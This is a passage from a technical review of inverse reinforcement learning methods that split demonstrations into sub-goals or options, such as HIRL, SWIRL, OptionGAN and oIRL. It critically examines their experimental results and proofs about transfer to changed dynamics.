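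Finally, HIRL applies maximum-entropy IRL to the ordinary features f and the progress vector together:

R(s, a, v) = θ_f·f(s, a) + θ_s·v

HIRL uses the same weights θ_f throughout the task, and progress only adds a constant to the reward. Two states therefore compare in the same way before and after a sub-goal, and the agent moves on because later stages give a higher bonus per step. Krishnan and colleagues describe the result as a sequence of local rewards, one for each value of v, but in this form HIRL learns something closer to a whole-task reward with memory.

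Krishnan and colleagues tested the rewards by training Q-learning agents on them. One comparison separates the value of the sub-goals from that of the inferred reward. It keeps HIRL's sub-goals and progress memory but replaces the inferred reward with the negative squared distance to the next sub-goal. In the table, the first number in each cell is the highest reward the agent reached. The second is the area under its learning curve, which is larger if the agent learned sooner.

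| Task | Task's own reward | IRL without segments | Distance to next sub-goal | HIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking with speed hidden | 0.31 / 27 | 0.44 / 33 | 0.93 / 123 | 0.96 / 334 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 0.94 / 3 | 0.92 / 44 | 0.91 / 21 | 0.99 / 66 |
| Two rooms (fetch a reward and return) | 1.09 / 16 | 0.76 / 16 | 1.75 / 19 | 1.58 / 17 |
| Pinball | 0.48 / 7 | 0.42 / 11 | 0.79 / 9 | 0.72 / 8 |

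In the parking task, the agent can't observe the car's speed, so it can't distinguish pulling up from backing in. The sub-goals and memory let it do so, and they account for nearly all of the improvement in final success. The inferred reward mainly speeds up learning. It matters more on Acrobot, but in the two rooms and Pinball the simple distance reward did better than the inferred reward on both measures.

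When the car could observe its speed, HIRL parked successfully 93% of the time after 1,250 episodes, compared with 60% for the baseline without segments and 17% for a policy copied directly from the demonstrations. With more training, IRL without segments reached 95%, so HIRL's advantage there was mostly speed. (The published learning-curve areas for this version may contain a copying error, since the figures for IRL and HIRL match those for a grid task to three decimal places.)

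Krishnan and colleagues also moved the parked cars and the starting position at random. HIRL performed well with new starting positions, and with obstacle shifts of up to about one standard deviation of the noise. They present this as evidence that the rewards are robust, but they describe running already learned policies in the changed environment, so this may be a test of policy transfer.

### What SWIRL changed

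The successor, sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning, appeared in the same year. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, keep the idea of recurring transitions but fit a separate local reward to each segment. In the longer journal version of *SWIRL*, the reward for segment i is

Rᵢ(s) = −(s − μᵢ)ᵀ Cᵢ (s − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the centre of the next sub-goal and the matrix Cᵢ determines how much each kind of deviation costs. If the demonstrations include actions, maximum-entropy IRL can fit Cᵢ. If they show only states, as a video might, SWIRL uses the inverse covariance of the states in the segment. Suppose that the demonstrators' steering angle has a variance of 0.01 in one segment and their sideways position a variance of 1, and the two are independent. The weights are then 100 and 1, so an error of 0.1 in the angle costs as much as an error of 1 in position. SWIRL thus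 infers what matters from what the demonstrators kept constant.

SWIRL also keeps only the clusters that contain a transition from every demonstration. It trains a single Q-function on the state and the current stage, so the agent can learn about shared dangers, such as a crash, across all the segments. In terms of options, it learns a sub-goal reward and a stopping region for each option, but the policy over options is fixed and always runs the next one in the sequence. SWIRL therefore cannot handle a task that needs the same steps in a different order.

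SWIRL's rewards depend only on the state, which is necessary but not sufficient for transfer to arbitrary dynamics under the theory of disentangled rewards. The researchers tested transfer by collecting 100 parking demonstrations and then changing the car so that turning right also made it accelerate. Each method had 500 attempts to learn in the new environment. Behavioural cloning fell from a 95% success rate to zero. Ordinary Q-learning did about as well as before, since it used nothing from the old environment. The success rate of the version of SWIRL that needs no dynamics model fell by 16%, and unsegmented IRL was also fairly robust. The agents trained again on the old rewards, so this tests reward transfer, but only under a small change in the dynamics.

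SWIRL was tested on Acrobot by lengthening the pendulum's second link after collecting 250 demonstrations. Behavioural cloning failed as soon as the length changed, and unsegmented IRL offered little advantage. SWIRL kept working until the link became much longer. At that point, the old sub-goals may have been wrong or unreachable. A new obstacle on top of a sub-goal would cause the same problem, because the agent must pass through the sub-goal region before it can move on to the next reward.

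SWIRL also worked on a da Vinci surgical robot. One task was to grasp a sheet of gauze, lift it and pull it flat. Scores closer to zero meant a flatter sheet. A policy copied from 15 whole demonstrations scored −7,591. When SWIRL cut the demonstrations into four segments and the robot copied each one separately, the score improved to −3,516. After 100 trials of practice on the segment rewards, it reached −3,110. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore came from cutting up the demonstrations, before the robot used the rewards.

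A second task gives better evidence for the rewards themselves. The robot learned a reward from five demonstrations of following straight lines on gauze, then used it to practise on curves for 25 episodes. On a curve with a 3 cm radius, its average tracking error was 0.57 cm, compared with 3.03 cm for a copied policy. The line-following reward relied mainly on the distance to the line in the camera image, which means the same thing on a straight line and a curve. On the tightest curve, with a 1.5 cm radius, the error rose to 2.44 cm.

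### Cutting where the reward changes

HIRL and SWIRL find the sub-goals before they infer any rewards. Bayesian nonparametric methods infer the segments and their rewards together. "Nonparametric" here means that the number of sub-goals can grow with the data, so nobody has to set it in advance.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Michini and How, labels every recorded state-action pair with the sub-goal it serves. Before taking the action into account, the method assigns a pair to an existing sub-goal with probability proportional to the number of pairs already assigned to it, and leaves a small probability for a new sub-goal. This rule is called the Chinese restaurant process, by analogy with restaurant customers who prefer busy tables.

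Suppose six pairs belong to a door and three to a key, and a new sub-goal counts as one pair. The probabilities are then 0.6 for the door, 0.3 for the key and 0.1 for a new sub-goal. The method multiplies each by the probability of the observed action under that sub-goal. If the action has a probability of 0.1 for an agent heading to the door and 0.8 for one heading to the key, the products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the key is four times as likely as the door. The algorithm repeatedly relabels all the pairs this way, revising the sub-goals as it goes.

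*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) describes the basic form of a sub-goal reward, which is a constant C at one goal state and zero everywhere else. It argues that this is general enough because sub-goals can be combined to reproduce more complex behaviour. The method also handles tasks that begin and end in the same state, which are hard to explain with a single reward. Its main drawback, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes, is the amount of computation it needs, especially with large state spaces and long recordings.

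*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) extended the approach to continuous states and turned the sub-goals into options. In one test, a person moved a switched-off quadrotor by hand. The algorithm found four sub-goals, and an autonomous quadrotor flew through them as waypoints. In another, it found six sub-goals in a 30-second drive with a remote-controlled car. The vehicles reproduced the demonstrated manoeuvres, so these experiments tested imitation more than transfer. Michini, Walsh and colleagues (2015) later published the journal version under the same title.

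A goal state cannot directly encode a preference about the route, such as avoiding a swamp on the way to a flag. This example comes from *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (Ranchod, 2017), a thesis that develops nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation, a method first published in 2015. The method fits a full maximum-entropy reward to each skill and derives the policy that reward implies. It then divides the demonstrations again according to which policy best explains each action, and repeats both steps. A hidden Markov model represents the transitions between skills, and demonstrations can share skills.

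Ranchod tested the method on simulated demonstrators who switched between known rewards. In the highway task, for example, they hit other cars, kept to the left lane or kept to the right. The method had to recover the skills and use them in the original sequence of tasks. In one condition it was given the true dynamics, and in the other it learned them from the same demonstrations.

| Domain | True skills | Skills found (true / learned dynamics) | Expert's reward | Reward with true dynamics | Reward with learned dynamics |
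| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 3 | 9.5 / 9 | 39,093 | 37,554 | 35,418 |
| Quadcopter | 3 | 6 / 6.1 | 82,616 | 79,488 | 78,235 |
| Boat | 3 | 12 / 14.2 | 20,225 | 17,724 | 16,111 |
| Robot arm | 5 | 15.4 / 10.8 | 82,616 | 62,314 | 22,112 |

The method found two to nearly five times as many skills as there were. In the highway and boat tasks, Ranchod found that it had mostly split true skills into several parts. That did little harm to the reward on the original tasks, but it leaves an agent with duplicates to choose between when it meets a new one. On the robot arm, the reward fell by about two-thirds when the method had to learn the dynamics. Ranchod attributes this to planning, since the segments were still fairly good. (The expert's reward for the arm is identical to the one for the quadcopter and may be a copying error.)

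A real robot arm then learned from eight demonstrations of making coffee, hot chocolate and mocha. The method found skills used to make all three drinks, such as moving to the pot and pouring. It also learned two versions of moving to each ingredient, one with the hand open and one with it closed, because it grouped each gripper action with the movement that followed. SWIRL assumes that every demonstration passes through the same sub-goals in the same order, so it would not suit this mix of recipes.

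### From segments to options

To use a segment and its reward as an option, the agent also needs to know where it may start the behaviour (the initiation set) and when to stop (the termination condition). *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) cuts the demonstrations into segments with nonparametric Bayesian clustering, infers a reward for each segment, and uses the results to generate new trajectories. It then learns the initiation sets and termination conditions from those trajectories with one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around a set of examples.

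The study demonstrated the method in the four-rooms domain. Because the new trajectories depend on the inferred rewards, an error in a reward can also change where its option starts and stops.

### Does a change in motion mean a change of goal?

Krishnan and colleagues justify the assumption behind HIRL with a simple model of the demonstrator. A linear controller steers the robot towards one target until it gets close, then another controller takes over with a new target, so each switch changes the linear motion. This model is reasonable for many physical tasks, since people often change how they move when they touch or grip something. But it only shows that a change of goal leads to a change in motion, whereas HIRL has to infer the goal from the motion.

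This inference can fail, as it does in Pinball, where the agent tilts a table to roll a ball around obstacles. Each bounce off an obstacle starts a new linear regime, so HIRL cuts the task into too many segments, even though the agent's goal has not changed. HIRL still reached a higher reward than IRL without segments (0.72 compared with 0.42), presumably because the bounce points were useful waypoints on the original table. They would probably be less useful if the obstacles moved.

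Requiring a change to recur across demonstrations does not solve the problem when the cause of the change is always in the same place. Suppose a robot must reach a flag 8 metres ahead, with a swamp halfway. Every demonstrator avoids the swamp by turning at a point 3 metres to the side of the midpoint, which makes the route 10 metres long. The turn recurs in every demonstration, so HIRL and SWIRL would treat it as a sub-goal. In a new task without the swamp, the agent would still walk 10 metres instead of 8, because its memory does not record the flag as reached until it has visited the turning point.

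Michini's method avoids this mistake if its model of the dynamics treats the swamp as impassable. Walking around it is then the shortest way to the flag, and one sub-goal explains the whole route. If the swamp is passable but unpleasant, the method needs an extra sub-goal at the turn. Ranchod's method could explain the route with a single reward for reaching the flag and avoiding swamp, if the features include swamp. With that reward, the agent would go straight ahead once the swamp was gone.

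The opposite error is to miss a change of goal. A drone that photographs one building on its way to another may fly in a straight line at constant speed, so there is no transition for HIRL to detect. Methods that segment demonstrations by reward have a similar difficulty when two goals require the same actions. In Ranchod's simulated arm task, closing the gripper was hard to distinguish from carrying an object to its destination, because the gripper also has to stay closed while the arm carries the object.

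### Goals that change with experience

Sometimes an agent's goal changes because of its history, as when an animal has drunk enough and heads home. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network to track this history. At each step, the network assigns a probability to each of K possible intentions, each with its own reward and policy. The method multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the observed action under that intention's policy. Suppose the network assigns 0.7 to searching for water and 0.3 to going home, and the action has a probability of 0.2 under the first policy and 0.8 under the second. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, and dividing by their sum gives a 63% probability that the animal is going home. The method then uses these updated probabilities to refit the rewards and the network, and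 repeats the process.

In a 5 × 5 grid, a simulated agent became more likely to give up on its goal each time it hit a barrier. The method recovered state values for the "abandon" intention with an average error of 5.60, compared with 6.12 for a method whose switches depend only on the current intention and 6.74 for one with a single reward. For the original goal, the single-reward method was the most accurate, with an error of 2.06 compared with 2.40. In recordings of ten mice in a maze, the method found three intentions, corresponding to seeking water, going home and exploring. It also predicted held-out behaviour better than a 2025 method also called SWIRL. These experiments measured how well the rewards explain behaviour in the original environment, and none trained an agent in a changed one.

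*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) avoids hard cuts altogether by letting the reward's weights vary over time:

r(s, a, t) = φ(s, a)·w(t)

Here φ lists the features of a state and action, and w(t) gives their weights at time t. The method first learns reusable patterns of behaviour, then derives the reward weights from them. Deriving the weights requires state values that are practical to compute only in discrete environments, so the study checks the recovered rewards only there.

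Sheng and colleagues also applied their method to human-operated robot arms, after converting the camera images into 2,048 discrete states. With four intentions and no labels, it separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. They had to choose the number of intentions themselves. The fit to held-out data kept improving up to six, the largest number they tried, so it gave no obvious stopping point. They used four for their illustrations because with five or more the segments became very short, and the new ones captured brief gripper adjustments instead of distinct stages of the task.

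## Do rewards learned for each option survive a change of physics or body?

OptionGAN and oIRL learn option rewards without dividing the demonstrations first. They use adversarial imitation to train the options and their rewards together against the expert's demonstrations, and they also learn when to use each option. In tests on simulated robots with altered gravity or altered legs, both mostly beat methods that learn a single reward. These results are limited evidence that the rewards can be reused, because OptionGAN learned its rewards in the new environment, and the two published descriptions of the oIRL experiments differ on whether the agent reused a reward or a policy.

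### OptionGAN: one gate for rewards and policies

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) designed *OptionGAN* to let agents learn from demonstrations recorded under different conditions. Their example is an agent that has to walk on the Moon after seeing people walk only on Earth. A single reward learned from many settings may average over them and fit none of them well, so OptionGAN gives each option ω its own reward r_ω(s) and policy π_ω(a|s).

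The policy over options, π_Ω(ω|s), acts as a gate. It gives each option a weight in each state, and the same weights apply to the policies and the rewards:

π(a|s) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) π_ω(a|s)

R(s) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) r_ω(s)

For example, if the gate gives two options weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards for the state are 0.8 and 0.3, the combined reward is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. This is called a mixture of experts, where the "experts" are the sub-networks, not the human or robot expert. OptionGAN uses one-step options, so the gate chooses again at every time step. Once the gate gives all the weight to one option in each state, mixing the options is the same as choosing one.

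Each r_ω is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state came from the expert. The discriminator takes only states as input, because a video of an expert does not usually show the exact actions. The baseline, IRLGAN, is GAIL without access to the expert's actions, and it has a single reward and a single policy.

A gate could easily end up blending the options. To prevent this, OptionGAN computes a separate loss for each option and takes their weighted average. In Henderson and colleagues' example, which uses squared errors, the right answer is 1 and two equally weighted options output 0 and 2. The blended output is exactly right, so its loss would be 0 and neither option would change. The average of the separate losses is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so each option has to become accurate on its own. Training also moves weight towards options whose loss is below the average for that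 state. The researchers checked a million states from 40 trained agents, and in every one the gate's weights were within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

OptionGAN updates the gate together with the rewards and updates the option policies separately, so the gate learns to divide the states by which reward best separates the expert from the learner. Nothing in the gate's update requires an option to complete a stage of the task. On the hopper, a one-legged robot, one option covered the foot rolling on landing and folding in before the flight, and the other covered the end of take-off and part of the flight. These are recognisable phases of a hop, but not sub-goals in the sense of places to reach.

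Four extra penalties shape how OptionGAN uses its options:

- L_b pushes each option's average weight over a batch of states towards 0.5.
- L_e pushes the average of the options' weights within each state towards 0.5.
- L_v favours a gate whose weights vary from state to state.
- L_MI discourages options from having similar rewards. For two rewards with correlation ρ it adds −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0 when they are uncorrelated and 0.83 when ρ is 0.9.

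As published, L_e cannot do anything. The gate's weights always sum to 1, so their average is ½ with two options and ¼ with four, whatever the gate learns. L_b does have an effect, and it can be harmful. With four options on the hopper, a strong L_b kept all of them in use, at between 21% and 27% each. With a weak one, two options dropped out and the robot learned faster. (A later section returns to options that drop out.)

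### The gravity test

Henderson and colleagues trained demonstrators at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times Earth's gravity and recorded ten demonstrations at each level. A new agent learned from all 40 at normal gravity. The table also includes results for ordinary imitation, where the demonstrators and the learner were under the same gravity. Scores are the true reward averaged over ten training runs, with standard errors.

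| Robot and demonstrations | Demonstrator | One reward | Two options | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, altered gravity | 3,658 | 2,775 ± 203 | 3,409 ± 81 | 3,464 ± 68 |
| Half-cheetah, altered gravity | 4,157 | 1,296 ± 178 | 1,679 ± 284 | 2,219 ± 232 |
| Walker, altered gravity | 4,218 | 3,230 ± 145 | 3,925 ± 139 | 3,769 ± 170 |
| Hopper, same gravity | 3,779 | 3,736 ± 152 | 3,641 ± 106 | 3,716 ± 18 |
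| Half-cheetah, same gravity | 4,157 | 3,213 ± 70 | 3,715 ± 88 | 3,616 ± 127 |
| Walker, same gravity | 5,529 | 4,159 ± 247 | 3,859 ± 505 | 4,239 ± 314 |

With altered gravity, options helped all three robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, gained 923 points from four options, which closed about a third of the gap to its demonstrators. The hopper and the walker gained fewer points but closed most of their gaps. With gravity unchanged, options made no clear difference for the hopper or the walker, although the half-cheetah still gained about 500 points from two options. Average scores also rose on two harder tasks without a change of gravity, a hopper facing a wall and a humanoid chasing a moving target, but the standard errors were larger than or close to the gains.

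The demonstrators earned their scores in the first three rows under their own altered gravities, so these scores are not upper limits at normal gravity. A walker trained on the true reward at normal gravity scored 5,529, while the best OptionGAN walker scored 3,925. For the half-cheetah's altered-gravity demonstrations, the table gives an average of 4,157, but the preprint, *OptionGAN* (2017), gives 4,182. The 4,157 may be a copy of the same-gravity average.

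The researchers call this one-shot transfer learning, but only the demonstrations came from elsewhere. The agent learned its policy, rewards and options from scratch at normal gravity, where the discriminators could adjust to its behaviour as it trained. The result shows that several rewards can make better use of mixed demonstrations than one reward can. To test whether the learned rewards are reusable, someone would have to freeze them and use them to train a new agent at another gravity.

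The gate mostly assigned the demonstrations at 0.75 times normal gravity to one option and those at 1.25 times to another. In the preprint's supplement, *OptionGAN* reports that the options specialised less clearly on the two more extreme gravities. The options therefore seem to have separated the demonstrations partly by gravity, which is useful but different from dividing a task into stages. This separation, rather than sub-goals, may explain the gains. Normal gravity also lies in the middle of the demonstrated range, while the Moon's gravity, about a sixth of Earth's, would be well outside it.

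Even the comparison between numbers of options is partly confounded. The baseline has one policy and one reward, while OptionGAN splits both, so the scores do not show which split helped. The researchers also used a weight of 10 for L_b with two options but 0.01 with four, so some of the half-cheetah's improvement from two options to four may come from the weaker penalty.

### oIRL: a reward of the AIRL kind for each option

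Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, tried to make each option's reward independent of the dynamics. Their method, option-inverse reinforcement learning, combines options with AIRL, the adversarial method that separates a state-only reward from the shaping. It has longer options with learned termination functions, and each option has its own discriminator, D_ω. This has the same form as AIRL's, but with the option's own policy π_ω and its own function f_ω:

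f_ω(s, a, s′) = r_ω(s) + γV_Ω(s′) − V_Ω(s)

Here r_ω is the option's learned reward, and V_Ω(s) is the value of state s averaged over the options that the policy over options might choose there. V_Ω acts as the potential. Because this formula uses the same potential for every option, the shaping terms cancel even when one option takes over from another.

OptionGAN's discriminators judge one state at a time. In oIRL, the loss for an option also includes later classification errors, because the choice of option affects what happens next. If l is the immediate loss, the total is

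L(s, a, ω) = l(s, a, ω) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) [β_ω(s′) L_Ω(s′) + (1 − β_ω(s′)) L(s′, ω)]

The first term in the brackets covers the case where the option stops in s′ and the policy over options chooses again. The second covers the case where the option continues. Suppose the immediate loss is 0.7, the option stops with probability 0.25, the later loss is 0.4 if it stops and 0.8 if it continues, and γ is 0.99. The total is 0.7 + 0.99 × (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8) ≈ 1.39. An option can therefore have a high loss in a state because it tends to lead to later behaviour that is unlike the expert's.

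The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Run the current options and record the states, the actions and which option was running.
2. From each recorded step, simulate one continuation in which the option stops and another in which it keeps running.
3. Compute the recursive loss from both continuations, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and update the discriminators.
4. Give each option the reward log D_ω − log(1 − D_ω), then update the option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options.

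The experiments use PPOC, a version of PPO for options, in the last step. The second step needs a simulator that can return to a saved state and try something else, which a physical robot usually can't do.

Venuto's (2020) master's thesis, *Robust Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Extended Actions*, presents a later version of the method. This version drops the recursive loss and adds a step that infers which option the expert was using at each moment. The step matters because the recordings have no option labels to show which of the expert's steps each discriminator should learn from. The inference combines how well an option predicts the expert's action with how likely the previous option was to stop. Venuto reports that oIRL is far worse than AIRL in complexity, training time and memory, and still attributes this to the recursive loss, so the thesis's experiments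 may have used the older algorithm.

### Are the option rewards really different?

The preprint includes a proof that oIRL recovers the true reward, adapted from the one for AIRL. Its main text gives the result as

r_ω(s) = r*(s) + c_ω

where r* is the true reward and c_ω is a constant for option ω. But r* has no ω, so every option learns the same reward except for a constant. In a task with a block to push and a target to reach, the pushing option would have the reward for the whole task, and so would the option for walking to the target. The options could still divide the work, since each has its own policy and termination function. But this would be a division of behaviour, and the learned rewards would not be sub-goal rewards.

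An appendix gives a more general version in which each option has its own true reward r*_ω, but the convergence proofs replace r*_ω with the shared r*. The experiments had no separate option rewards to recover, because the demonstrations came from ordinary PPO agents without options, each trained on a single reward. For the walking robots, this reward was forward speed plus a small constant, minus penalties for large actions and hard contact with the ground. A policy trained this way may have recognisable stages, but there is no correct option reward to compare with what oIRL learned. The action penalty, though small, also breaks the assumption that the true reward depends only on the state.

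Unequal constants can bias the choice between options, as explained earlier. The preprint bounds the resulting error in the options' values at roughly the largest constant. However, its own derivation first shows that

error ≤ γ × error + max c_ω

which only guarantees an error of at most max c_ω / (1 − γ). The experiments used γ = 0.99, so the bound should be 100 times the largest constant. Suppose one option's reward is too high by 0.1 per step and the others are correct. If the agent keeps running that option, its value can rise by as much as 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, and in a maze where reaching the goal is worth 1, the agent might never switch to another option. Nothing in the proof makes the constants equal. The published theorem that the values converge to the optimal ones therefore does not follow.

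There is also a gap where the proof brings in the termination function. The formula for f_ω uses V_Ω(s′) as the value of the next state, as if the agent always chose a new option there. If the option continues, the value should be that of the running option, Q(s′, ω). The correct average is

(1 − β_ω(s′)) Q(s′, ω) + β_ω(s′) V_Ω(s′)

Suppose the current option is worth 5 in the next state, the average over options is 8, and the option stops with probability 0.25. The correct value is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.75, but the formula uses 8. The two values are guaranteed to agree only if the options last one step or all have the same value. Otherwise, r_ω may absorb some of the difference, which depends on the dynamics, even though the reward is supposed to be independent of them. The proof therefore works best for one-step options, which OptionGAN uses and oIRL was meant to go beyond.

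None of this means that oIRL must fail in practice, but the case for its rewards rests on the experiments.

### Ants with altered legs and grids with moved lava

Venuto and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and then changed its body in two ways. Big Ant has legs twice as long, and Amputated Ant has one shortened leg. Both have the same number of joints as the original, so the old policy can still run. These tests are therefore closer to a change of dynamics than to a move between robots with different inputs and outputs, such as the three-link and four-link arms mentioned earlier.

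Both ants had three tasks: walking, reaching a goal in a maze with two turns, and clearing a path to a target by walking round a block and pushing it aside. There were also two grid tasks, LavaCrossing and FlowerMaze. In LavaCrossing, the agent had to get through an opening in a row of lava, and the opening moved from the middle of the row to the right-hand end. In FlowerMaze, lava blocked the path on the right during training and the path at the top afterwards.

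The table gives the scores from the preprint, averaged over 100 runs for the ants and ten for the grids. The last column is for PPO trained on the true reward.

| Task | AIRL | oIRL, two options | oIRL, four options | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Ant, walking | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Amputated Ant, walking | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Big Ant, maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
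| Amputated Ant, maze | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Big Ant, pushing | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Amputated Ant, pushing | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| FlowerMaze | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The maze and pushing scores for the ants are roughly success rates. In the grids, a success in n steps scores 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n_max is the time limit, and a failure scores 0. An average of 0.64 could therefore come from failures, slow successes or both. (No run can score exactly 1, so the figures of 1.00 must be rounded or rescaled.)

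oIRL beat AIRL on all eight tasks with four options, but with two it did worse on the Amputated Ant walking task. The gains were largest for Big Ant in the maze and pushing tasks, where oIRL closed half or more of the gap between AIRL and the true reward. In the walking tasks, the best version of oIRL closed less than a fifth of that gap. This fits the idea that options help more when a task has clear stages, although results on FlowerMaze also improved very little.

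None of the methods got Big Ant to walk well, possibly because its longer legs put it in states missing from the demonstrations, with a different body height and different contact forces. The theory of disentangled rewards deals with changes in how one state leads to another, and assumes that the learned reward is correct in every state. But a neural network's output can be wrong for states unlike those in its training data, even if the reward contains no shaping.

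The preprint's transfer tables have no error bars. A difference such as that between 0.64 and 0.67 over ten runs could easily be due to chance. The preprint describes the results of oIRL and AIRL as quite similar on the standard imitation tasks, where nothing changed after training.

### Did the agent reuse a reward or a policy?

According to the preprint, the researchers ran the trained policy in the new environment, which they call direct policy transfer. If so, the experiments do not test reward transfer, because the agent never used the learned reward in the new environment. A good learned reward could still have helped the original policy generalise.

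In the thesis, Venuto instead writes that the researchers kept the reward, trained a new policy on it in the new environment, and measured the true reward that policy obtained. The thesis adds OptionGAN as a baseline. The ± figures in the thesis are standard deviations for the walking tasks, and presumably for the others.

| Task | AIRL | OptionGAN | oIRL, two options | oIRL, four options | True reward |
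| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Ant, walking | −11.6 ± 1.1 | −13.3 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.6 | 142.9 |
| Amputated Ant, walking | 134.3 ± 8.4 | 94.4 ± 8.2 | 135.0 ± 13.2 | 173.2 ± 15.2 | 335.4 |
| Big Ant, maze | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Amputated Ant, maze | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Big Ant, pushing | 0.22 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 0.90 |
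| Amputated Ant, pushing | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.12 | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 0.74 ± 0.13 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 1.00 |
| FlowerMaze | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 1.00 |

All sixteen oIRL scores are higher in the thesis than in the preprint, but five of the eight AIRL scores are identical to the last digit. These matches would be very unlikely if the AIRL agents had used an old policy in the preprint's experiments and trained a new one in the thesis's. The preprint may have described the procedure wrongly, with the AIRL agents retrained in both sets of experiments. Alternatively, the thesis may compare retrained oIRL agents with AIRL policies that had no further training, which would be unfair to AIRL. The thesis doesn't make clear which is right, since its text on FlowerMaze still describes transferring the agent's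 policy.

An older result makes retraining somewhat more plausible. AIRL's 134 for Amputated Ant is close to the score that Fu and colleagues got by retraining their disabled ant on its AIRL reward, and far above the negative score of their transferred GAIL policy. This comparison is only suggestive, because a robot with only one of its legs shortened may still be able to move forward with its old policy. The LavaCrossing result also makes retraining more plausible. An agent that repeated its old route through the middle would walk into the lava and score 0, so AIRL's 0.64 would be surprisingly good for a transferred policy unless the training grids varied.

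The preprint's most dramatic result is also smaller in the thesis. AIRL's score on Big Ant's pushing task is 0.02 in the preprint but 0.22 in the thesis, which reduces the improvement with four options from more than twentyfold to about threefold. The thesis does not explain the change, and still describes AIRL's reward on this task as very minimal.

If the thesis describes the procedure correctly, it contains the better evidence for reward transfer. With four options, oIRL outperforms AIRL on most tasks by a margin that is large relative to the variation between runs. However, Venuto trained several policies with different random seeds on one transferred reward, so the error bars include variation from retraining the policy but not from relearning the reward. Adversarial training can be unstable, and one lucky reward could give good results for every policy trained on it.

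OptionGAN did worse than AIRL on all eight tasks. In the gravity test its discriminators could adapt to the learner, while in these tests its reward was presumably frozen. The comparison suggests that several rewards are not enough for transfer, and that separating the reward from the shaping also matters. However, these tests also differ from the gravity test in that the ants' demonstrations all came from one body.

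It is still unclear how much of oIRL's advantage comes from its rewards and how much from its options, which the AIRL agents lack. Two more runs could separate these explanations: an agent with options trained on AIRL's reward, and an agent with a single policy trained on oIRL's rewards. The second agent would need a rule for combining the rewards, such as OptionGAN's gate. If the options explain the gain, the first agent should do nearly as well as oIRL.

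The AIRL baseline could probably be stronger too. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou recommend switching to SAC for the new agent, but the oIRL experiments used the PPO family throughout. Some of AIRL's poor scores may therefore be due more to the training algorithm than to the quality of its reward.

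## When the goal moves, does a learned reward add anything to learned options?

Moving the goal is an easier test than changing the physics or the body, because the agent can reuse its old options. A learned reward is useful here only if it does better than reusing those options. In the main experiment on this question, a reward learned from options sped up training after the goal moved, but the new agent had no options. Several other methods handle a moved goal without inferring a reward from demonstrations.

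### How OCR-IRL turns options into rewards

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) infers a reward for each option from the expert's behaviour. Its method, OCR-IRL, extends one that Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli developed for policies without options. OCR-IRL is given the expert's options, including their policies and termination functions, the policy over options, and recordings that label each step with the option in use. It therefore doesn't have to find the sub-goals.

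The method assumes that the expert can't gain anything by slightly adjusting its options. The gradient of the expected total reward, which measures how that total responds to small changes in the options' parameters, must then be zero. This gives one condition for the option policies and one for the termination functions:

Σ μ(s, ω) ∇π_ω(a|s) Q(s, ω, a) = 0

Σ μ₁(s, ω) ∇β_ω(s) A(s, ω) = 0

Q(s, ω, a) is the value of action a in state s while option ω is running, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The weights μ and μ₁ are discounted measures of how often the expert is in each state with each option running. A(s, ω) is how much better it is to stay with ω than to let the policy over options choose again. Both conditions are linear in the unknown Q, so linear algebra gives a set of basic solutions, called Q-features, from which we can build all the others.

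Suppose an option has one parameter, which sets the probability of moving right in two states, and the expert visits the first state twice as often as the second. If moving right instead of left gains 1 in the first state, it must lose 2 in the second for the gradient to be zero, since 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The gradient is also zero if moving right loses 1 in the first state and gains 2 in the second. These two rewards rank the actions in opposite ways, so a zero gradient is not enough to identify the reward.

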